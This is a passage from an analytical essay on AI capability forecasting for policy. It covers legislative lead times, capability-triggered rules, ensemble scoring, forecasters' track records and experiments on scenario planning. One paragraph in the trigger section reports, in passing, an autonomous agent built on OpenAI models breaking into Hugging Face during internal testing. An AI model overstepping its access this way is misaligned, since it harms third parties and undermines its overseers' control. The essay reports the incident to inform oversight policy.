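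Laws have lead times too. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. A federal testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. But most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

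If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of its measures would start in December 2028, within months of when AI could do month-long tasks on the OECD's accelerating path. In those 18 months, the time horizon could grow between sixfold and 18-fold. Members of Congress therefore have to write rules that suit the whole range of AI systems that might exist when the rules start. An ensemble can help them more than a description of current AI, as long as they use its forecasts for the start date rather than the date of the vote.

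Some delay is unavoidable because a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The emergency power is a crude safeguard for the accelerating future until the rest of the law is in place. It would be of little use if the government did not yet have the evaluators to tell which model to halt.

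Other laws show how much start dates vary. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam notes that California's transparency law for large AI developers took effect in January 2026, that New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. At the seven-month pace, the first Illinois auditors would face systems with time horizons about 11 times longer than those on the market when California's law began. Federal bills must first pass, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to do so even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

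### Policies triggered by measured capability

A government can also decide now what it will do once a measurement reaches a set level. Unlike a signpost, such a trigger commits officials to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar for companies in November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his outline for legislation includes safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

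The attraction is that nobody has to agree on a forecast. People who expect a stall can accept a strict rule because they think it will never apply, and people who expect acceleration know that it will apply in time. But a forecast comes back in through the lead time. If a measure must be working when the time horizon reaches *H*, takes *L* months to set up, and the horizon doubles every *T* months, the trigger has to be at

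$$h_{\text{trigger}}=H\cdot 2^{-L/T}$$

Suppose a safety regime takes 18 months to set up and must be ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The government should start when AI can complete 27-hour tasks if the task length it can handle doubles every seven months, but at 9 hours if it doubles every 131 days. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, so at the faster pace the government should have started already. If setup took 90 days instead, the two starting points would be 119 and 99 hours. Shortening the setup time makes the policy depend much less on the forecast pace.

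The trigger also needs a measurement that is still reliable at the threshold. METR's January test suite could not have reliably shown whether a model had passed 27 hours, and the interval for Opus 4.6 includes both of the 18-month triggers. With a measurement this noisy, it makes sense to start with a cheap, reversible step, such as hiring staff and drafting rules, and to require stronger evidence for the expensive steps.

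Legislators may prefer figures that are easier to check. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, with rules due 90 days after enactment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the Act would apply only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Accountants can verify both figures, but neither measures capability. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model for months, however capable it was, because it would have no prior-year earnings.

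The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A similar breach might not trigger the bill's powers, because this one began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

A company can also set a trigger for itself. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Because Anthropic itself judges whether it has met this condition, a government that relied on such a promise would want an outside evaluator to make that judgement.

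The ministry could build a trigger into its plan by buying the site and hiring a small team now, then starting construction once two models from different companies pass a measured threshold. Suppose this would cost 1, 2, 4 and 6 in the four futures. The average is 3.25, lower than for building now or waiting, and the largest regret is only 1. The plan also stays cheapest on average if an editor adds a second stall to the set, though waiting would still be cheaper if acceleration were impossible. The advantage on average cost would disappear if the preparation cost just £3 million more. The plan also depends on the trigger firing in time. If the threshold were too high, the cost under acceleration would climb back towards 10, the cost of waiting.

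## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

A ministry that has based a policy on an ensemble will eventually want to know how good the forecasts were. Weather centres compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, using several measures because each one misses something.

### Coverage and rank histograms

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within a stated range. A forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time in the long run. With four exchangeable members, the range from the lowest forecast to the highest should contain the outcome 60% of the time.

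Coverage is only informative over many forecasts. In ten independent cases, the range of a calibrated ensemble of four will contain the outcome four times or fewer about 17% of the time. A forecaster can also raise coverage by making every range very wide, and a near miss lowers coverage as much as a large one.

A rank histogram gives more detail. For each forecast, the analyst sorts the *n* members and notes which of the *n* + 1 places the outcome takes among them. The histogram shows how often each place occurs across all the forecasts. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, the bars should be about equal. Tall bars at both ends mean the members are too close together, and a hump in the middle means they are too far apart. A tall bar at only one end means the forecasts are biased.

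METR's measurements from early 2026 would all fall in the top bar of the histogram for the OECD paths, but they are too closely related to count as much more than one case. For 2030, the histogram will contain only one outcome, too few to distinguish one shape from another.

### A worked score in doublings

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures both how far a forecast was from the outcome and whether its range was wide enough. It takes the probability the forecast gives to values up to *x*, subtracts a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, squares the difference and adds it up over all *x*. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the forecast. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the distance from that value to the outcome.

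For members *x*₁ to *xₙ* and outcome *y*, the usual estimate is

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first part is the mean distance from the members to the outcome. The second is a credit for spread, without which the best strategy would be to put every member at the same central value. The fair version changes only the divisor of the credit:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

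Suppose four members forecast 1, 4.6, 8 and 12 doublings of the time horizon by mid-2030, and the horizon doubles 10 times. The members miss by 9, 5.4, 2 and 2 doublings, which is 4.6 on average. The forecasts in the six pairs of members differ by 3.6, 7, 11, 3.4, 7.4 and 4 doublings. These differences add up to 36.4, and the double sum is 72.8 because it counts each pair twice. The usual score is therefore 4.6 − 72.8/32 = 2.325 doublings, and the fair score is 4.6 − 72.8/24, or about 1.57.

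The two differ because the double sum has *n*² terms, and the *n* terms that compare a member with itself are always zero. Dividing by *n*² includes those zeros in the average, so an ensemble of four receives only 75% of the credit it should get for spread, while an ensemble of fifty receives 98%.

Forecasters who get too little credit for spread can improve their average score by reducing it. If the members and the outcome come from bell-shaped distributions with the same centre, the usual score is best on average when the members' standard deviation is

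$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n^2+2n-1}}$$

times that of the outcome. This is 96% for fifty members but only 63% for four. The outcome would then fall outside the range of the four about 56% of the time, instead of the 40% that a calibrated ensemble should have.

The worked example shows the same bias. If the editor had written "8 doublings" in all four accounts, the usual score and the fair score would both be 2. The usual score ranks that overconfident set above the original, and the fair score ranks it below.

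The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability density that a forecast gives to the outcome, can err in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015) fitted a bell curve to a small ensemble and found that the uncorrected score was best for ensembles with too much spread. Someone comparing two small sets of AI forecasts could therefore favour the narrower or the wider one just by choosing a different score.

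### Why the fair score does not suit chosen scenarios

Whether the fair score is justified depends on how the ensemble members were generated. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) traces the idea to work from 2013, which assumed independent and reliable members, and to a 2014 extension to exchangeable members. Even weather centres may not quite meet that condition. Leutbecher noted in 2017 that ECMWF's method of generating members was not fully consistent with exchangeability.

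Scenario editors deliberately break the condition, because they choose each member while looking at the others. Suppose the editor in the example moves the fastest member from 12 doublings to 15.3, the uncapped OECD figure. The mean distance to the outcome rises by 0.825, but the fair credit for spread rises by the same amount, so the score stays at 1.57, as it would if the editor wrote 100 doublings. With only two members, one below the outcome and one above it, the fair score is a perfect zero however far apart they are.

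Forecasters who draw members at random cannot exploit this, because a wider distribution doesn't guarantee that the draws land on both sides of the outcome. An editor can put members on both sides by writing one absurdly slow future and one absurdly fast one. The usual score does penalise the move to 15.3 doublings, but only slightly, rising from 2.325 to 2.53.

Roberts found a related problem in software that corrects weather ensembles. When the correction made members depend on each other, tuning it for the best fair score produced ensembles with too much spread. In small ensembles, the fair score could be further from the correct value than the usual score.

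For chosen scenarios, it is better to score probabilities that somebody has stated. If an official gives each of the four futures 25%, the forecast consists of those four points and the usual formula scores it exactly. For unequal weights *wᵢ* the formula becomes

$$\text{CRPS}=\sum_i w_i|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j|x_i-x_j|$$

Weights of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% would give a score of 2.53 in the example, slightly worse than equal weights, because the outcome was nearer the fast end. If nobody states weights, there is no probability forecast to score. One can still record whether the outcome fell inside the range and which account came closest.

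Forecasters who state percentiles can receive a score for each one. The rule Leutbecher gives penalises a 75th percentile that is too low three times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Averaging this score over all percentiles gives the CRPS.

### Obstacles to scoring AI forecasts

Even an ideal score needs many outcomes to separate good forecasters. If one forecaster gives each of a series of events a 60% chance and another gives each 70%, it takes about 84 independent events before the gap between them is twice the standard error of the observed frequency. ForecastBench, which tests AI models and people on short-dated questions, shows this difficulty. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several leading AI systems could not be statistically distinguished from superforecasters.

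Questions about AI take longer to resolve. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 111 questions commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Many such questions also depend on the same pace of progress, so a dozen correct answers may reflect one lucky guess about that pace.

Benchmarks are awkward to use as outcomes because their problems change or scores approach the maximum. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarterly set of problems soon after the survey closed. A comment under the post notes that GPT-5.2 solved five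 of only 15 problems in that set, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. Changes in the benchmark's problems might explain the difference, but a forecaster's error still depends on which figure the scorer accepts.

A starting value can be just as uncertain. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reviewed her prediction that the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies would reach about $17 billion in December 2025. The reported result was $30.5 billion. That was almost seven times the survey's baseline of $4.5 billion, but less than five times another estimate of the baseline, $6.4 billion. Cotra had made the forecast by multiplying the survey's baseline, so part of the error may have come from the survey.

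Scenarios are harder to score because their wording is often too loose to settle whether they came true. One remedy is to name a judge in advance. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP asks its members which of three scenarios the panel will choose in 2030 as the closest match to what happened. Such questions will have clear answers, but the answers will be about people's opinions. If the panel's idea of "rapid progress" shifts before 2030, as the UK office's capability scale did between editions, a forecaster could be right about the technology and still get a poor score.

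Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If governments restrict chips because of a forecast of rapid progress, and progress then slows, the forecast will look wrong even though it was a good guide to what would have happened otherwise. Scorers can account for this by treating the policy assumptions as part of the forecast. The UK scenarios assume no new intervention by the UK government, so if Britain passed a significant AI law, it would be unfair to score their figures for adoption or jobs by comparing them directly with what happened.

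That leaves fewer forecasts to score, and nobody observes what would have happened under a policy the government did not choose. Skill on ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

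### Scoring short-dated indicators instead

An editor who doesn't want to wait until 2030 can give each scenario forecasts that resolve every few months, on topics such as time horizons, company revenue, data centre capacity and the share of working hours in which people use AI. Twenty indicators a quarter would produce 240 outcomes in three years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, each quarter's 20 outcomes would provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Twelve quarters of such results would still be much better than a single outcome in 2030.

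It is unclear whether success on these questions predicts success on the 2030 ones. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This is good evidence of lasting skill, but it covers less than a year. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

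The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find such a link. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about risks by 2100. The short-term results therefore can't help a reader decide whether the worried or the unworried forecasters deserve more trust. It is not yet known whether short-term skill is useful over longer periods, because the long-term questions haven't resolved. The next group resolves in 2030 and will provide the first real test at around eight years.

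Short-dated questions can still reveal an error that a whole panel shares. If forecasters assume a seven-month doubling time and the true figure is 131 days, their forecasts will be 1.1 doublings too low after a year and about five too low by mid-2030. An editor could notice the error after a year and correct the 2030 forecasts without knowing which forecaster is best. Short-dated scores therefore seem more useful for adjusting an ensemble than for choosing its members.

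### How the forecasters have done

The clearest record comes from the 2022 tournament. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
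| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four results surprised both experts and superforecasters in the same direction, and each surprised the superforecasters more. But all four came from progress in language models, so they are weak evidence that experts forecast better in general. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

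The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. An earlier set of AI forecasts also erred in both directions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

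The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

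*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from research, industry and policy who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert forecast a best score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed both forecasts more than three years early.

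The programming forecasts failed even faster. On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, the median expert predicted scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey. However, a quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' forecast implies a doubling every seven months, as in the OECD's Progress Continues scenario. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded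 the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with almost eight months left in the year.

Respondents to the same survey predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, so superforecasters expected faster progress than experts this time. If the horizon doubled every seven months from May's figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's median dates for it were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Nobody can score those dates yet, but treating them as independent of the errors above would be unwise.

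Panellists have slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and again nine months later to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and superforecasters' by 0.39. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that a group's forecast can change just because different people take part, so it matters that the institute surveyed the same people. The post also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

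### Individual forecasters and company leaders

Todd, a member of LEAP, made five formal forecasts and counts three as inside the stated intervals, although some of those questions were still open. The other two, 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, were much too low. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was still well above the panel's average. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. If all the members of a panel forecast this way, they will share the error.

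Cotra's forecasts, registered in December 2024, were somewhat too high on almost every benchmark for 2025 and far too low on revenue. The exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after Cotra had answered. Forecasters who follow AI closely therefore don't always underestimate benchmark scores, and a single announcement can decide whether a one-year forecast looks accurate.

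For the end of 2026, Cotra gave a median 50% time horizon of 24 hours and a median combined revenue of $110 billion, with a 60% chance that revenue would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so the revenue forecast may again prove low. Whoever scores the time horizon forecast will have to decide whether METR's longer November tasks measure the same thing as the suite Cotra had in mind.

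Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

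Todd considers company leaders a little too optimistic but more accurate than most, since what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd also rates AI 2027 well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions by September 2026, and only the one about a mathematics olympiad gold medal came true. One of the failed predictions was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized claims, and five is a very small sample, but Todd's review also depends on which statements one counts. Neither source can replace a panel whose members answer the same questions before anyone knows the results.

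The record gives a ministry some reason to raise a panel's median forecast for benchmark scores or time horizons, but much less reason to do so for the wider economy. Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue, and people used AI in 5.7% of working hours at the end of 2025, when most panellists had expected about 4%. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The evidence therefore doesn't support a labour ministry moving its job-loss forecasts three or more years earlier because the panel's FrontierMath forecast was that much too late.

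## Testing whether decision-makers benefit

An ensemble can score very well and still not benefit the ministry that uses it. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how well it matches what happens, and value is how much decision-makers benefit from using it.

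Outsiders can rarely check consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996) could not assess it when they compared weather forecasts with observations. Consistency is even harder to check when scenarios lack probabilities, because their authors have not stated a belief to compare with their private one.

The quality of forecasts does not determine their value to a decision-maker. Suppose the laboratory is worth building if the time horizon doubles more than five times by 2030, and the ministry has already decided to build it. If four forecasts lay between 9.5 and 10.5 doublings and the horizon doubled 10 times, they would be very accurate but worth nothing to the ministry, which would have built the laboratory anyway. Now suppose the ministry had planned to do nothing, the forecasts lay between 6 and 9 doublings, and the horizon doubled 13 times. Every forecast would put the horizon too low by a factor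 of at least 16, but they would have persuaded the ministry to build, saving £150 million under the invented costs used earlier for accelerating progress.

A better forecast can even be less useful. Murphy notes that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality when only one aspect of quality is measured. Suppose a take-off has a 25% chance, and a precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 20%. A forecast of 15% is closer to the true chance than a forecast of 60%, but only the 60% forecast leads the ministry to take the precaution.

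### The cost-loss model

The cost-loss model quantifies a forecast's value to a user who can pay *C* to avoid a loss *L*. The user should pay when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*, the threshold used earlier for the laboratory. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson measures this value as a share of the saving that a perfect forecast would bring.

Let *o* be the event's base rate. Without a forecast, the user either always pays *C* or never acts and loses *oL* on average, whichever is cheaper. With perfect forecasts, the user pays *C* only when the event is coming, which costs *oC* on average. If the average expense with the actual forecast is *E*, the value is

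$$V=\frac{\min(C,\,oL)-E}{\min(C,\,oL)-oC}$$

A perfect forecast has a value of 100%, and one that is only as good as the base rate has a value of zero. A forecast that leads the user to do worse than they would with the base rate has a negative value.

The same forecast can be much more valuable to some users than to others. Richardson examined five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02. A single forecast gave users with a *C*/*L* of about 0.3 up to 40% of the possible saving, but nothing to users below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the full ensemble were better for every user and helped a much wider range of them, because each user could act at a different probability threshold.

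### What four members are worth

A user who counts the members of a four-member ensemble can get only five probabilities: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. To see how much this limits the user, imagine 630 separate occasions on which a damaging event might happen. The event's probability varies between occasions and averages 20%, with low probabilities more common than high ones (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4). On each occasion, whether each member predicts the event and whether it happens are independent draws with that probability. On average, the results would be as follows.

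| Members showing the event | Occasions | Times the event happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 315 | 35 | 11% |
| 1 | 180 | 40 | 22% |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 3 | 36 | 16 | 44% |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

Even with these ideal members, an event that appears in none of the four forecasts happens 11% of the time, and one that appears in all four happens only slightly more than half the time.

Suppose a user can pay £5 million to avoid a loss of £100 million, so that paying is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds 5%. Always paying would cost £3,150 million over the 630 occasions, and a perfect forecast would reduce this to £630 million. A user who takes the counts literally pays on the 315 occasions when at least one member shows the event, which costs £1,575 million. The user also suffers 35 losses on the other occasions, which cost £3,500 million and bring the total to £5,075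 million. The value of the ensemble is therefore (3,150 − 5,075)/(3,150 − 630), or −76%, and this user would have done much better to ignore it and always pay.

The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. In the third column, the user knows how often the event follows each count and uses those frequencies instead of the counts.

| *C*/*L* | Counts taken literally | Counts corrected | Exact chance known |
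|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −76% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | −7% | 0% | 23% |
| 20% | 28% | 28% | 41% |
| 30% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| 50% | −2% | 1% | 6% |

The ensemble is least useful to users with cheap precautions. Correcting the counts stops it from harming these users but doesn't help them, because even the lowest count means an 11% chance, which is high enough that they should always act. An ensemble of fifty members, with its counts taken literally, would give the user with a 5% threshold a value of 8%. For the ministry's laboratory precaution, which has a 20% threshold, the ensemble provides about two-thirds of the value that knowing the exact chance would provide.

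Precautions that cost little relative to the loss they prevent seem to be common. Richardson lists published cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads. All are well below 0.25, the smallest nonzero probability that a four-member ensemble can give. Many precautions against an AI catastrophe probably have ratios in the same range.

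A user can do better than counting members by spreading a small probability curve around each one, as Machete and Smith recommend. But the user has to choose how wide to make the curves. Weather forecasters choose the width using an archive of past forecasts and outcomes, which a ministry with four accounts of AI in 2030 doesn't have.

### Why one AI decision is different

The model's measure of value depends on a base rate, and nobody has one for AI take-offs. It also averages over many decisions, and the value table assumes that ensemble members are exchangeable. A ministry using four chosen scenarios to plan one laboratory doesn't have many decisions to average over, and its scenarios aren't exchangeable.

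Other assumptions are easier to relax. If the precaution prevents only part of the loss, Richardson replaces *L* with the part it prevents. A £20 million precaution that would prevent half of a £100 million loss therefore has a threshold of 40%, not 20%. Repeated false alarms may also reduce users' trust in forecasts. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes this effect, along with losses that compound, and finds that such assumptions often change the conclusions. A science ministry that publicly prepares for a take-off that doesn't happen may find it harder to get funding when the next warning comes.

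The simple model also assumes that a precaution reduces the loss from an event but not its probability. That is true of protecting an orchard from frost, but a policy that slows AI development could also make a take-off less likely.

Nobody can price the loss from a badly managed take-off, but Richardson's version with utilities lets the ministry set a threshold for acting without agreeing on a sum. An official compares paying for the laboratory for certain with accepting some chance of facing a take-off without it. The threshold is the chance at which the official finds the two equally bad. A cautious official will name a lower figure than *C*/*L*.

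None of this shows whether officials would use an ensemble well. Doswell and Brooks argue in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that the relationship between a forecast's accuracy and its value is too complex to work out from theory, so forecasters have to measure value by working closely with users.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

The easiest method is to ask users whether the forecasts helped, but their answers can be wrong. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal randomly divided 68 business students into three groups. All the students saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six products, forecast the next week's sales and decided how much to produce. One group saw only the sales figures, and the other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

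The students with scenarios did worse. Their forecasts missed the true average demand of 125 units by about 24 units, compared with 17 for the students without them, and their production plans met less of the demand. They still rated the scenarios 4.3 for usefulness in forecasting, on a scale of 1 to 5. They seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. Officials who have just read about a surprising AI result could similarly accept the take-off scenario and dismiss the slow one.

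This was a somewhat unfair test of scenarios, because the sales figures varied randomly around a fixed level and the scenarios contained no real information about them. The scenarios also did not make the students less overconfident, which they might have done even without that information. Nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, greatly underestimated how much demand could vary.

Counts of uptake have a similar weakness. The Government Office for Science says that departments used its first set of scenarios widely and that the set is in regular demand. This is good evidence that officials want such documents, but the office aims to improve policy options and make government better able to anticipate and regulate AI. Officials might ask for scenarios because they improve decisions, or because a plan that cites them is easier to defend.

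### Experiments on scenario planning

Some of the best evidence from practising planners comes from American transport agencies. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three workshops on real investments with a 30-year horizon. The participants, whom the agencies had chosen for their knowledge, included company executives and government planners. They gave their recommendations in advance, studied one scenario in a group, and then heard how other groups had judged the same investments in different scenarios.

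The first workshop, at a state transport department, produced 343 pairs of before-and-after judgments, and the second, at an ocean port, produced 285. More than half of the judgments changed in each workshop, but overall confidence did not. At the port, it averaged 81% both before and after. In earlier experiments with students, scenarios lowered confidence in one case and raised it in another, so there is little reason to expect them to correct overconfidence.

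In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from specific projects to funds that the agency could allocate later. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts worked with several scenarios.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to keep their options open, but the study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The significance tests also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. And flexible investments are not always better. If the region urgently needed a bridge, setting money aside for later would have been a mistake.

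The workshops also give a reason not to show officials a single scenario. After the port's experts studied only one scenario, those who changed their minds tended to move towards investments that were useful in that scenario and away from those that were wasteful in it. An official who reads only about a take-off would probably shift in the same way, whether or not one is likely.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to the choice that editors of AI ensembles face. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. The forecasts were best-estimate probabilities, according to a project description from the Center for Climate Systems Research. Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies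 that performed well across the whole range of futures, apparently mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

Whether extra attention to the worst case improved their decisions depends on how likely that case was. The attention is probably useful for a ministry facing a plausible catastrophe. But if the worst case has a 1% chance and guarding against it costs a fifth of the possible loss, focusing on it wastes money.

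Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game that players could win only by changing strategy partway through. Players who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it, though the exercise helped less when the old strategy had been very successful. Because the game always rewarded switching, it could not show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon plans that still work.

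*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and such ratings can be misleading, as they were for Goodwin's students.

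These experiments suggest that scenarios change what people choose, usually towards flexibility and protection against bad outcomes. There is much less evidence that the new choices are better. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, call experiments on scenario planning extremely rare. They know of none that both randomly sampled participants from the people who would use the method and randomly assigned them to groups. They also note that there are at least 23 ways of creating scenarios, so a result for one may not hold for another.

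Evidence from economic forecasting suggests that more information about uncertainty does not always help. Rholes and Petersen (2020) ran a laboratory economy in which participants forecast inflation and their expectations affected it. Central bank projections that gave a single figure reduced disagreement and helped participants forecast rationally. When the bank added a probability distribution, much of the benefit disappeared, forecast errors grew and the bank lost credibility. A central bank wants people to share its expectations, which is not the purpose of an AI ensemble, so the same harm might not occur. The result is still a good reason to test how officials respond to probabilities before making them standard.

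### Following real decisions

Laboratory tasks leave out the budgets, ministers and deadlines that shape policy. A study could include them by comparing departments' plans from before and after they used a set of scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six actions the UK office recommends, several of which would be visible in a written plan. Assessors who do not know which version came first could check whether each plan names something to monitor, identifies a future in which it would fail, or separates what the department can do now from what depends on others.

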